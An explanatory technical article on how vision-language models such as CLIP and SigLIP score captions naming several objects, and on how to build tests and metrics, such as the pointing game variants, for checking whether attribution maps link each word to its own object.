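# Captions that name several objects: how vision-language models spread relevance over an image, and how this is tested

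## How a model scores a picture against a caption that names several objects

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes both images and text. One common type is the dual encoder. It converts an image and a text separately into one vector each (a list of several hundred numbers), then scores the pair by comparing the two vectors. People use dual encoders to search photo collections with a typed phrase and to sort pictures into categories without training a new classifier. The image half also often supplies the visual input for models that answer in text.

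The running example is a photograph of a cat, an apple and a butterfly on a tablecloth, with the caption "a cat, an apple and a butterfly". A caption that names several objects is a joint query. A dual encoder returns a single similarity score for the photograph and caption, so a user can't tell from the score whether it came from the cat, the apple, the butterfly or the tablecloth.

### From patches and tokens to one number

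The best-known dual encoder is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). In its usual form, the image encoder first cuts the picture into small squares called patches. ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model, divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and ViT-B/16 uses a finer 14 by 14 grid. A butterfly in the corner of the picture may fill a single patch on the coarser grid.

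Each patch becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers in which every patch can take in information from every other. An extra vector, the class token, passes through the same layers and collects information from all the patches. After the last layer, CLIP projects the class token to the final size and discards the patch vectors. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the final outputs of the patches therefore play no part in the score. A patch affects the score only through the information the class token took from it within the layers.

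The text encoder receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words. CLIP has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the example caption uses about eight, plus a start marker and an end marker. Each position in the text can draw only on the positions before it, so the end marker is the only one that can draw on the whole caption. The encoder's output at the end marker becomes the text vector.

The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. With $f(I)$ for the image vector and $g(T)$ for the text vector,

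$$s(I,T)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(T)\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is higher when the vectors are closer to pointing in the same direction.

CLIP's image encoder does not use the caption. The photograph has the same vector whether the user types "a cat", "an apple" or "a parking meter", and only the text vector changes. Mentioning a butterfly in the caption therefore does not make CLIP search the image for one.

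### Contrastive training

Both encoders learn their vectors through contrastive training. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and fed them to CLIP in batches of 32,768. Within a batch of $N$ pairs there are $N \times N$ ways to put an image with a text, and only $N$ of them are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the others. For one image $I_i$ the penalty is

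$$-\log\frac{e^{\,t\,s(I_i,T_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,t\,s(I_i,T_j)}}$$

where $t$ is a learned scale. The fraction is the share that the true caption $T_i$ takes in competition with every caption in the batch, and a matching term makes the images compete for each caption. The goal, in the words of Radford and colleagues, is to predict "which text as a whole is paired with which image". No part of this penalty checks that the word "apple" has anything to do with the apple.

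*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which replaces the competition with a separate yes-or-no decision for every image-text pair. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps that loss and adds training in captioning, locating described regions and reconstructing the features of hidden patches. Its training text covers 109 languages. SigLIP 2 also uses a further attention layer to pool its patch outputs into the image vector, so those outputs do feed into the score.

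### One caption or three

The model encodes the joint query's three objects as one text vector, then compares that vector with the image's to produce a single score. If the example scores 0.30 in CLIP, that number is hard to interpret on its own, because CLIP's training penalty depends only on differences between scores. Adding 0.1 to every similarity in a batch would leave the penalty unchanged. SigLIP learns an offset as well as a scale, so a user can convert its score into a probability of a match, but that probability applies to the whole caption rather than to each object.

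Comparing the scores of two captions does not reliably show whether an object is in the picture, because naming an absent object can raise the score. "A cat, an apple and a butterfly" should score higher than "a cat and an apple" if the butterfly is there, and lower if it is not. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, tested the second case on photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They took a short correct description, added one plausible but wrong detail, and checked by hand that the detail was wrong. CLIP gave the correct, shorter text the higher score in 34.0% of cases, and in 40.2% when the wrong detail was an object. Random choice would give 50%.

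Kargi and colleagues blame training on whole captions, which does little to make the model learn the parts of a caption. They instead train the model on single phrases against slightly altered wrong ones, which raises accuracy on added objects to 73.6%. In their control experiments, however, ordinary contrastive fine-tuning on COCO already reached 62.6% on objects, so much of the trouble with lists of objects may come from unfamiliar data rather than whole-caption training. Ordinary fine-tuning did not help with wrong relations, such as "on" for "under", where nearly all the improvement came from the new training.

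An alternative is to score the image separately against "a cat", "an apple" and "a butterfly". This takes little extra computation, since the image vector is computed only once, and it gives a score for each object, but the three scores do not combine well. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, encoded each object of a rendered scene as its own phrase. These phrase vectors retrieved fine-grained attributes almost perfectly when used singly. When they were averaged into one query vector, a correct image appeared in the top ten for only 9.4% of queries, compared with 23.0% for CLIP with the ordinary joint caption. Adding up the separate scores would rank the images identically, so it would do no better, and it allows a high score for the cat to make up for a low score for a missing butterfly.

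The joint caption did better in that test but still did not do well. Prakash and colleagues also drew plain images of three coloured shapes, with captions that only listed them, such as "blue circle, green star, red pentagon". CLIP ranked the right image first at most 3.5% of the time.

The score for a single object is also an unreliable measure of whether that object is present. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP with one prompt for each of COCO's 80 object classes. The measure was mean average precision, which reaches 100% when, for every class, all the images that contain it rank above all those that do not. CLIP scored 36.9%, and a conventional image classifier fine-tuned for the task scored 78.5%. Given how often CLIP's top-ranked class was correct, Chen and colleagues would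 have expected 65.8%, and they conclude that the model responds to the most prominent object and neglects the rest. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, because their formulation passes the 80 scores through a softmax. This makes the scores add up to a fixed total, so a high score for one object lowers the scores for the others.

Separate queries also show how the model handles "a butterfly" on its own, but a user who typed the joint caption wants to know what the butterfly contributed to the joint caption's score.

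### Attributions and relevance maps

An attribution is a number that measures how much one part of the input raised or lowered the model's output. A relevance map shows the attributions of all the patches as a heat map over the picture, typically with red for patches that raised the score and blue for patches that lowered it.

A first-order attribution gives one number for each patch or word, so it doesn't show which word went with which patch. A second-order attribution, also called an interaction, gives one number for each pair of inputs, such as the word "cat" and one patch. For the example caption on the finer CLIP grid, a first-order method returns 196 numbers for the picture and about eight for the text, while a second-order method returns about 1,568 for the word-patch pairs alone.

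Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, argue that explaining a dual encoder requires a score for each pair of image patch and caption token. Each term in the numerator of the cosine similarity multiplies a component of the image embedding by a component of the text embedding, so a patch's contribution depends on the words in the caption. Their method produces a three-dimensional array of scores, with two dimensions for the patch grid and one for the tokens. The slice for "butterfly" is a relevance map for that word within the joint caption. A first-order map covers the caption as a whole, so it could highlight all three objects and look the same even if the model had matched "apple" to the butterfly and "butterfly" to the apple.

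### Presence, matching and binding

Three different questions hide behind "does the model understand this caption?", and evidence on one often passes for evidence on another.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) gives a strict criterion for recognising concepts, under which every concept present in the image must score higher than every absent one. In the example, the lowest-scoring of "cat", "apple" and "butterfly" must still score higher than "dog", "pear" and every other absent object. Because the criterion concerns only scores, a model could meet it without linking any word to a place in the image.

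A model can correctly detect that an object is present without matching its word to the right region. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, show a picture of a doll hanging between two parking meters, where the strongest interaction joined the word "doll" to a patch containing the printed word "dollar". A model can also rely on an object's surroundings, since a baseball field is good evidence for a bat even if the model hasn't located the bat. Moeller and colleagues collected the cases in which less than a fifth of a word's positive attribution fell inside the box around its object. About half came from scenes such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields, where certain objects nearly always appear together.

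Binding means keeping track of which property belongs to which object, and it matters only when the caption mentions properties. A picture of a red apple and a blue butterfly contains the same colours and objects as a picture of a blue apple and a red butterfly. Uselis and colleagues require a model to recognise the combinations as well as the individual colours and objects, and CLIP often fails at this when it compares pictures with captions. The plain example caption cannot reveal this failure because it mentions no properties.

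### What the explanation method adds

A relevance map reflects the attribution method that produced it as well as the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." For instance, anyone using such a method has to choose whether an absent patch is black, blurred, or replaced with something typical, and the choice changes the relevance scores. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they ordered the inputs identically.

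Results for CLIP vary just as widely with the method used. Moeller and colleagues counted how often the patch with the highest attribution for a word fell inside the box around the named object. With the same CLIP model on COCO, it did so 79.0% of the time under their own method and 21.4% under a simpler one that multiplies the final patch outputs by the token outputs. We can infer little from the lower figure about how well CLIP's score connects words to regions, because the simpler method uses patch outputs that CLIP discards before it computes the score.

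Baniecki and colleagues found a similar range on images assembled from four photographs. They measured how much of the word-patch attribution had the expected sign, positive on the word's own object and negative elsewhere. Scores for a single CLIP model ranged from 0.28 to 0.92, while random numbers scored 0.25. First-order maps scored lowest, but they contain no word-patch pairs, so they could hardly have scored higher whatever the model was doing.

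Choosing among the methods that score well is harder. Moeller and colleagues' method scored 0.92, and the best variant from Baniecki and colleagues scored 0.86. Their ranking reverses in another test, which removes patches and words in order of importance and records how the similarity changes. Such reversals also occur with models other than CLIP. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines tests that are all meant to measure how accurately an explanation reflects a model's behaviour but rank the same two explanations differently.

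## Building test pictures and captions with several named objects

To check whether a method has matched "apple" to the apple, a tester has to know which region of the picture each word refers to. The tester can assemble the picture from photographs of single objects, choosing where each one goes, or use ordinary photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the objects.

### The four-tile test

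Baniecki and colleagues built their pictures from ImageNet-1k, where each photograph has one of 1,000 class labels. They chose ten classes, used all 50 validation photographs of each, and grouped the classes into ten sets of four. For each set, they made 50 pictures by tiling four photographs, one from each class.

Each caption then adds one name to the previous one. For a picture of a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, the first caption names only the banana, the second adds the cat, and the fourth names all four. The picture always contains all four tiles, so every caption but the last leaves at least one unnamed.

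| Names, in the order the caption adds them | Longest caption before "goldfish" or "ipod" appears |
|---|---|
| goldfish, husky, pizza, tractor | none |
| cat, goldfish, plane, pizza | 1 name |
| banana, cat, tractor, ball | 4 names |
| husky, banana, plane, church | 4 names |
| pizza, ipod, goldfish, banana | 1 name |
| ipod, cat, husky, plane | none |
| tractor, ball, banana, ipod | 3 names |
| plane, church, ball, goldfish | 3 names |
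| church, pizza, ipod, cat | 2 names |
| ball, husky, banana, tractor | 4 names |

(The right-hand column matters for SigLIP, whose tokenizer splits those two names.)

Ten sets of 50 pictures make 500 inputs for each caption length, or 2,000 picture-caption pairs over the four lengths. The 500 pictures contain 2,000 tiles taken from only 500 photographs, so each photograph appears four times on average. Banana, tractor and ball also occur together in three of the ten sets. Because of this repetition, an error bar that treats the 500 pictures as independent would be too narrow.

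The score is pointing game recognition, the share of word-patch attribution that has the expected sign. The test treats a word's whole tile as its "own object". Baniecki and colleagues reasonably call this "pseudo ground-truth", because an ImageNet photograph often contains more than its label mentions. If the attribution for "banana" falls on the fruit bowl or the table underneath, the test still counts it as correct. A high score therefore means that the word was linked to the right photograph, but not necessarily to the object inside it.

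### Two objects in one photograph

Moeller and colleagues used natural photographs from COCO to test whether CLIP can tell two objects apart. They sampled pictures with at least two object classes, each appearing exactly once. For each pair of objects, they computed the attribution between a word and its own object's box, and between the word and the other object's box. They call the second cross-attribution.

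The "exactly once" condition ensures that each object's name has only one correct region. In a photograph of two cats, the word "cat" has two, and attribution on one cat would be counted as a mistake if the tester had picked the other.

Test builders also have to match the words in the captions to the boxes. COCO's boxes have fixed class names, but its captions are free text, so a box may be labelled "cat" where the caption has "kitten". In a broader localisation test on the same collection, Moeller and colleagues matched words to boxes with a dictionary of synonyms. They also required each box to be larger than one patch, since a relevance map cannot locate anything more finely than that. This gave them about 3,500 picture-caption pairs. Flickr30k, another captioned collection, already links phrases to boxes and supplied 8,000 pairs.

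A synonym dictionary misses words that nobody listed, and it can match a word used in another sense. For example, if a photograph shows a desk with an apple on it, the dictionary would match "Apple" in the caption "an Apple laptop" to the box around the fruit.

Natural photographs have the shared backgrounds, touching objects and things that belong together that the tiles remove, but they give the tester less control. The two-object rule allows the boxes to overlap, so a cat asleep on a chair puts some patches in both boxes, and attribution on those patches counts as right for one word and as cross-attribution for the other. People writing captions probably mention only the large, central objects, so a test restricted to objects in the caption leans towards easy ones. If they also tend to name the main object first, then size, prominence and order of mention vary together, and the tester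 can't tell which of them produced a difference.

Sampling by the model's own score adds another bias. For their removal tests on COCO, which are separate from the four-tile test, Baniecki and colleagues kept the 1,000 pairs that CLIP scored as most similar. This is reasonable when the aim is to explain a high score, but a matching test sampled this way would leave out many of the pictures the model fails on.

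COCO's 80 classes include cats and apples but not butterflies, so it cannot supply all the boxes for the running example. A test with a cat, an apple and a butterfly has to be built from tiles or newly annotated photographs.

### Finding the cats, apples and butterflies

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists all 1,000 classes, but a plain text search of the list is a poor way to choose among them. A search for "apple" returns "pineapple" and "custard apple" but misses "Granny Smith", the only class of real apples. A search for "butterfly" finds five classes (ringlet, monarch, cabbage, sulphur and lycaenid) but misses the sixth, which is labelled just "admiral". A search for "cat" finds the five kinds of domestic cat, but also "Madagascar cat", which is a lemur.

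The validation set has 50 photographs per class, which gives 250 of cats, 300 of butterflies and 50 of apples. The number of apple photographs limits the test to 50 four-tile pictures if no photograph appears twice. The training set, with roughly 1,300 photographs per class, would allow many more.

The caption can use a broader word than the label, as Baniecki and colleagues also did. Going by the class numbers, their "cat" is a tiger cat, their "ball" is a soccer ball and their "plane" is an airliner. ImageNet's own "plane" class is a carpenter's tool, so anyone who rebuilt their test from the names alone could use pictures of the tool instead of airliners.

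Using a broad word for pictures from a narrow class limits what can be concluded from the result. Granny Smiths are green, so a low score for "apple" might mean only that the model associates the word with red fruit. Scoring the same pictures with the caption "an apple" gives a baseline. If the relevance for "apple" already falls outside the apple's tile with that caption, the other names in the joint caption did not cause the miss.

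The choice of classes can matter more than any other design choice. For each class, Moeller and colleagues measured the share of a word's positive attribution that fell inside its object's box, using a CLIP model trained on the web collection LAION. The average was 0.92 for sheep and 0.07 for snowboards. The results of a test with three nouns therefore mostly reflect those particular nouns, and researchers would need to test many more sets before generalising to joint queries.

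Somebody should also check every photograph for unlabeled objects. A picture labeled only "tabby" may have a bowl of apples in the background, and then "apple" has a second correct region that the scoring counts as wrong.

### Names that split into several tokens

Having one relevance map per token is awkward when an object's name spans several tokens. For the SigLIP models, Baniecki and colleagues left out the games with "goldfish" or "ipod" because the tokenizer splits both names.

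Suppose a tokenizer splits "goldfish" into "gold" and "fish". The map for "gold" might highlight a yellow banana while the map for "fish" highlights the fish, and it is unclear which map represents the word. A method that deletes tokens may barely change the score by removing "gold", because the remaining "fish" still describes the goldfish well enough.

Dropping the two names solves the problem but makes the test much smaller. Only three of the ten sets keep all four names, which leaves 150 of the 500 inputs. If shorter captions are kept whenever they end before either dropped name, there are 400 inputs with one name, 300 with two and 250 with three. The three complete sets are also very similar. All three contain a banana, and two differ only in that one has a cat and the other a husky. If the CLIP averages still cover all ten sets, comparing CLIP with SigLIP at four names partly means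 comparing different pictures. Scoring CLIP on the same three sets would fix this.

Tokenizers tend to keep frequent words whole and split rare ones, so allowing only single-token names also biases the test towards common objects, which the models have probably seen most often.

Moeller and colleagues avoid the restriction by selecting all the tokens of a name and adding up their attributions, which works because their method's attributions are additive. The sum can hide opposite effects among the pieces of a name. If one piece contributes +3 on a patch and the other −1, the word gets +2. If a score adds up absolute values, the result also depends on the order of the steps. The patch counts as 2 if the tester adds the pieces before taking the absolute value, and as 4 if the tester takes the absolute values first.

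For the running example, it is safest to run every model's tokenizer on the exact caption before collecting results. "Butterfly" most needs checking, because a split into "butter" and "fly" would produce two ordinary words for quite different things. Using the class label "Granny Smith" instead of "apple" would guarantee at least two tokens.

### Wording the caption

The caption "A cat, an apple and a butterfly" contains three names and five other tokens (three articles, a comma and "and"), and those five receive attributions too. The tester has to decide beforehand whether to count "an" as part of the apple's name, ignore it, or treat it as a separate word, because someone who decides after seeing the maps can pick whichever option gives the better score.

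A bare list, "cat apple butterfly", removes the question but looks less like the model's training captions. It does suit methods that delete words, because deleting "apple" leaves a shorter list, whereas deleting it from the sentence leaves "a cat, an and a butterfly". Neither form is clearly better, and I would trust a ranking of methods more if it held for both.

The order of the names needs more care. The four-tile test never changes the order within a set, so in one set "banana" always comes first and "ball" always comes last. In CLIP's text encoder, earlier names can affect how later ones are encoded, but not the reverse. If "ball" scores lower than "banana" in that set, the cause could therefore be the object or its place in the caption. Positions are better balanced across the sets, where each of the ten names comes first exactly once, but "husky" never comes last and "tractor" comes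 last twice.

The fixed order also ties caption length to particular objects. In its set, the ball is named only in captions that name all four objects. A change in score from three names to four therefore mixes the effect of a longer caption with the effect of naming the ball. Leaving out each of the four names in turn would separate the two effects.

A useful control is to replace one object in a correct caption with a different but plausible one. Moeller and colleagues call the results hard negative captions and prepared 100 such COCO pairs by hand. In the example, the altered caption could be "a cat, an apple and a dragonfly". The picture stays the same and the caption is still ordinary English, so if the attribution between the last word and the butterfly's tile does not fall, the map probably depended on something other than the word.

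### Placing the tiles

Three names have 6 possible orders and four tiles have 24 possible arrangements, which makes 144 versions of every picture-caption pair. Rotating the names through three orders and the tiles through four arrangements covers the main risks with only 12 versions, because every name still takes every place in the caption and every object takes every corner. For 50 pictures, that makes 600 inputs. Rotation keeps some names next to each other ("apple" comes straight after "cat" in two of the three orders). Using all six orders removes this pattern but doubles the test to 1,200 inputs.

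With some models, the borders between tiles cut through patches. CLIP ViT-B/32 takes a picture 224 pixels wide and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid of 32-pixel patches. In a two-by-two layout of equal tiles, the borders run through the middle of the fourth column and the fourth row. Of the 49 patches, 13 then contain parts of more than one tile, and the central patch contains a corner of all four. Only nine patches per tile are free of other objects. The finer 14 by 14 grid avoids this problem because the borders fall between the seventh and eighth columns and rows. The version of SigLIP 2 with 32-pixel patches also avoids it, because it takes a picture 256 pixels wide and divides it into an 8 by 8 grid.

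A tester who compares those two coarse models on the same layout could mistake this difference in geometry for a difference in matching. The simplest remedy is to leave the 13 mixed patches out of the score. The tester could also shrink each tile to 96 pixels and fill the mixed patches with a plain grey cross, but this makes the picture look even less like a photograph.

The visible borders between tiles may also make the task too easy. Each object has its own lighting and background, enclosed by a hard straight edge, which helps the model separate the objects in a way that a photo of a single real scene would not. Cutting the objects out and pasting them onto one background removes the borders but leaves sharp outlines around the objects. Rendering the whole scene avoids both problems. The ComCO dataset uses rendered scenes to control object size and order of mention.

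Objects in tiles of equal size can still differ in size themselves. A butterfly in close-up can fill its tile, while the cat in the next tile is a small shape on a sofa. If "butterfly" then gets the stronger attribution, the butterfly's size could explain the result as well as the word could. Cropping each photograph to a similar margin around its object evens out the sizes and removes some of the background that the scoring would otherwise count as part of the object.

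### What to put in the fourth tile

When a caption names three objects and the picture has four tiles, one tile should match nothing in the caption, which helps distinguish two kinds of error. If "apple" gets positive attribution on the butterfly tile, the model or the attribution method has confused two named objects. If it gets positive attribution on the unnamed tile, the caption can't have caused the confusion, and it is more likely that the tile is eye-catching or resembles an apple. When the caption names all four objects, every misplaced attribution falls on another named object.

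The difficulty of the test depends on what is in the fourth tile. A tractor is an easy distractor. A lemon resembles the apple in size and shape, and a dragonfly resembles the butterfly. A daisy looks like none of the three named objects but often appears in photographs with butterflies, so it tests whether the model also links the word "butterfly" to flowers. ImageNet has classes for all of these, but the daisy photographs need checking because some may contain a butterfly. An iPod would be a bad choice because "apple" is also the name of its maker.

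The daisy addresses the main weakness of the tile design, which is that bananas, cats, tractors and soccer balls seldom appear in the same scene. A model that has learned only which objects occur together therefore has few opportunities to make mistakes. Testing the same words with an unrelated fourth tile and then with a related one would measure how much of the model's success depends on using objects that seldom appear together.

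## Scoring whether each word was matched to its own object

Once a method has produced a relevance map for each word, the tester has to turn hundreds of these maps into a score. Testers use four measures of matching, each with different criteria, so the same maps can score perfectly on one and no better than chance on another.

In a small invented example, the picture has four tiles, and the caption names the cat, the apple and the butterfly but not the tractor. Each tile counts as a single patch to keep the arithmetic short.

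| Word | Cat tile | Apple tile | Butterfly tile | Tractor tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | +6 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| "apple" | +2 | +4 | −1 | −1 |
| "butterfly" | −1 | +1 | +3 | −1 |

In the formulas below, $A_{w,p}$ is the attribution between word $w$ and patch $p$. $R_w$ is the word's own region, which is the box around its object in a natural photograph or the object's tile in an assembled picture.

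### Pointing game accuracy

Pointing game accuracy is the share of words whose strongest patch lies in their own region. Over $n$ words,

$$\mathrm{PGA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{p}A_{w,p}\in R_w\Big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. All three words in the example peak on their own tile, so the accuracy is 3 out of 3. It would still be 3 out of 3 if "apple" scored +3.9 on the cat tile instead of +2, because only the peak counts.

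Larger objects are easier to hit by chance. A randomly chosen patch will land on a cat that fills 60% of the photograph 60% of the time, but on a butterfly that fills 2% of it only 2% of the time. An accuracy figure from natural photographs therefore means little without the chance level for the same boxes.

Ties are a less obvious problem. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that Quantus, a software package for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any of the tied strongest pixels lies on the object. Every pixel of a patch has the same value, and a patch covers 256 pixels in ViT-B/16 and 1,024 in ViT-B/32, so a patch that only touches the edge of the butterfly can count as a hit. The paper also reports that LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that hide whole groups of neighbouring pixels at once, lose most of their advantage when a single pixel is drawn at random from the tied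 ones. Those tests used image classifiers, but comparing a coarse CLIP model with a finer one has the same problem unless both maps are first averaged to the same grid.

### Pointing game energy

Pointing game energy uses the whole map instead of its peak. It is the share of a word's positive attribution that falls inside the word's own region:

$$\mathrm{PGE}_w=\frac{\sum_{p\in R_w}A^{+}_{w,p}}{\sum_{p}A^{+}_{w,p}},\qquad A^{+}=\max(A,0)$$

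"Cat" scores 6/7 (0.86), "apple" 4/6 (0.67), and "butterfly" 3/4 (0.75). The +2 that "apple" has on the cat tile now lowers its score.

Work on image classifiers already used the same ratio. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) applies it to grids of photographs from different classes and calls this the grid pointing game. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over an $n \times n$ grid scores $1/n^2$, or 0.25 for four photographs. *How to Probe* (2025) uses the grid version for ImageNet and the energy version for any dataset with boxes or object outlines. Outlines are stricter because a box around a butterfly with open wings also contains a lot of background.

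The energy score ignores negative attribution. If both −1s in the "butterfly" row became −10s, the word would still score 0.75. A word with no positive attribution anywhere has no energy score, so the tester has to either count it as zero or leave it out, and leaving it out would make the model look better than it is.

Middling values are also ambiguous. Moeller and colleagues found that they often come from attribution that spills outside the box onto the surroundings, such as the tennis court around a player. They report the median and the full distribution of energies. This is sensible because an average of 0.5 could mean that every word scored 0.5, or that half the words scored 1 and the rest scored 0.

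### The share of negative cross-attributions

Neither accuracy nor energy distinguishes between a word that is indifferent to another object and a word that counts against it. Moeller and colleagues measure this with the sign of the cross-attribution. For every pair of a word $w$ and a different object $v$, they add up the word's attributions inside the other object's box and check whether the total is negative. Over the set $Q$ of such pairs, the share is

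$$C=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(w,v)\in Q}\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{p\in R_v}A_{w,p}<0\Big]$$

The three named objects in the example form six pairs, of which three are negative. The share is therefore 50%, the same as chance, even though accuracy was perfect. Counting the unnamed tractor as well raises the share to six out of nine. Anyone reporting this measure should therefore state whether unnamed objects count.

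The measure uses only the sign of a box's total, so −0.01 counts as much as −10. The total can also hide positive values, since a box with +5 on one half and −6 on the other counts as negative. A map that is negative everywhere scores 100%, so the measure is useful only alongside the share of words that are positive on their own object, which Moeller and colleagues also report.

### Pointing game recognition

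Pointing game recognition (PGR), the score that Baniecki and colleagues use for the four-tile test, puts both requirements into one number. It divides the correct attributions (positive on the word's own tile, negative elsewhere) by all attributions, using absolute sizes throughout. With $A^{-}=\max(-A,0)$ for the size of a negative attribution,

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\sum_{w}\Big(\sum_{p\in R_w}A^{+}_{w,p}+\sum_{p\notin R_w}A^{-}_{w,p}\Big)}{\sum_{w}\sum_{p}\lvert A_{w,p}\rvert}$$

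In the example, the correct part for "cat" is 6 on its own tile, 1 on the apple and 2 on the tractor, or 9 out of 10. For "apple" it is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 out of 8, because the other 2 fell on the cat. For "butterfly" it is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 out of 6. In total, 20 out of 24 is correct, so PGR is 0.83.

With real pictures, the formula takes absolute values patch by patch. If the +6 on the cat tile were the sum of +8 on some patches and −2 on others, the tile would add 8 to the correct part and 2 to the wrong part. A noisy map therefore scores lower than a smooth one with the same totals.

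PGR also pools the words before dividing, so words with strong attributions dominate the score. If the "butterfly" row were a tenth as strong and had every sign wrong, the correct part would be 15 out of 18.6, and PGR would still be 0.81. Averaging a separate score for each word would give (0.90 + 0.75 + 0)/3 = 0.55, which reflects the failure on "butterfly".

The more important test is whether PGR falls when two objects are swapped. If the rows for "apple" and "butterfly" were exchanged, the correct part would fall to 9 + 3 + 1 = 13 out of 24, or 0.54, and pointing game accuracy would fall to one in three.

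PGR detects the swap only if the tester follows the formula. In an appendix, Baniecki and colleagues describe the calculation more loosely than they define it, using a caption that names a banana and a cat. The description adds up the positive attributions between the two words and the two named tiles, then the negative ones between the two words and the unnamed tiles. Read literally, this counts a positive attribution between "banana" and the cat as correct. On the running example, this version gives 21 out of 24 both before and after the swap, so it could not test matching. The published scores evidently follow the formula, because under the loose version a mostly positive map would score close to 1 whenever the caption names all four tiles, and the maps that ignore the words score far below that.

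### What a map can score without matching anything

Whether a score of 0.83 is good depends on what a map could score without matching words to objects. The simplest such map is a first-order one, which gives each patch one number and uses that number for every word.

Assume first that it has no negative values. Each word then earns only the share of the map that lies on its own tile. With $k$ named objects and shares $s_1,\dots,s_k$,

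$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{s_1+\dots+s_k}{k}\le\frac{1}{k}$$

since the shares cannot add up to more than 1. If the cat, apple, butterfly and tractor tiles hold 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 of the map, three named objects give 0.9/3 = 0.30. No improvement in the map could lift it above 0.33.

| Map given to every word | 1 name | 2 names | 3 names | 4 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible map without negative values | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
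| Shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| The same positive value everywhere | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Random signs (average) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same negative value everywhere | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last two rows show that a map can score 0.5 or more without connecting any word to its object. Choosing the sign of every attribution at random gives an average score of 0.5, whatever the sizes of the attributions. A map with the same negative value everywhere is wrong on the word's own tile and right on the other three, so it scores 0.75. On a grid of nine tiles, it would score 0.89.

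Baniecki and colleagues state that a random baseline scores 0.25. This is true of random numbers that are never negative, and it matches the score of an even map in the grid pointing game, which may be where it comes from. When every attribution is positive, PGR is energy pooled over the words. But the methods that PGR is meant to compare produce both positive and negative attributions, for which the random level is 0.5. A score of 0.5 is therefore chance level for these methods, and the swapped map, at 0.54, is barely above it.

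High scores need a different comparison. When the caption names all four tiles, a single map copied to every word can't score above 0.75 even if it has negative values. Each positive patch is correct for one word out of four and each negative patch for three out of four. If $N$ is the negative share of the map's absolute total, then

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{(1-N)+3N}{4}=\frac{1+2N}{4}$$

A score above 0.75 requires a map that treats the words differently. The second-order methods that Baniecki and colleagues tested on two CLIP models score 0.77 to 0.92 when the caption names four objects, so some exceed 0.75 only slightly.

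If the caption leaves an object unnamed, a method can get a perfect score by copying the same map for every word. For example, if the caption leaves out the tractor, a copied map that is negative on the tractor tile and zero everywhere else scores 1.0, because all three words are "correctly" negative there. An unnamed tile is useful for diagnosing errors, but it also makes it easy for a method that ignores the words to score well.

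Publishing the two halves of PGR separately would remove most of these difficulties. Let $o$ be the share of all absolute attribution that lies on the words' own tiles, $a$ the positive fraction of that share, and $b$ the negative fraction of everything else. Then

$$\mathrm{PGR}=o\,a+(1-o)\,b$$

In the running example, 13 of the 24 units lie on the words' own tiles and all 13 are positive, so $a$ is 1. Of the other 11 units, 7 are negative, so $b$ is 0.64. The plain average of $a$ and $b$ is 0.82, close to the PGR of 0.83. The two scores differ on uniform maps, where the average is 0.5 whether the map is all positive or all negative. Random signs also give an average of about 0.5. When all four tiles are named, the average is exactly 0.5 for any single map copied to every word.

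### How first-order methods got a score at all

PGR is computed from a number for each pair of word and patch, which first-order methods don't produce. Baniecki and colleagues say they assume all interactions are zero for these methods. That makes both the numerator and the denominator of the PGR formula zero, so the score is undefined. Their results nevertheless include scores for first-order methods, which fall with each object added to the caption. GAME, a first-order method for explaining CLIP, scores 0.61 with one object named, 0.43 with two, 0.33 with three and 0.28 with four.

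The paper does not explain how the missing numbers were filled in, so anyone who wants to rely on those rows would have to trace the calculation in the released code. The scores fall roughly as $1/k$, as they would if one map had been copied to every word. But GAME scores 0.28 with four names, whereas a copied map without negative values would score exactly 0.25.

The copied map may have had some negative values. By the formula for four names, a score of 0.28 requires 6% of the map to be negative, and the 0.37 scored by first-order Shapley values would require 24%. Alternatively, each patch's number may have been multiplied by the number the method gave to the word. For example, the cat tile might hold 0.4 of the image's relevance and the other three tiles 0.2 each, with the four words holding the corresponding shares of the text's relevance. The products would then also score 0.28, with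 no negative values. The published figures fit either explanation.

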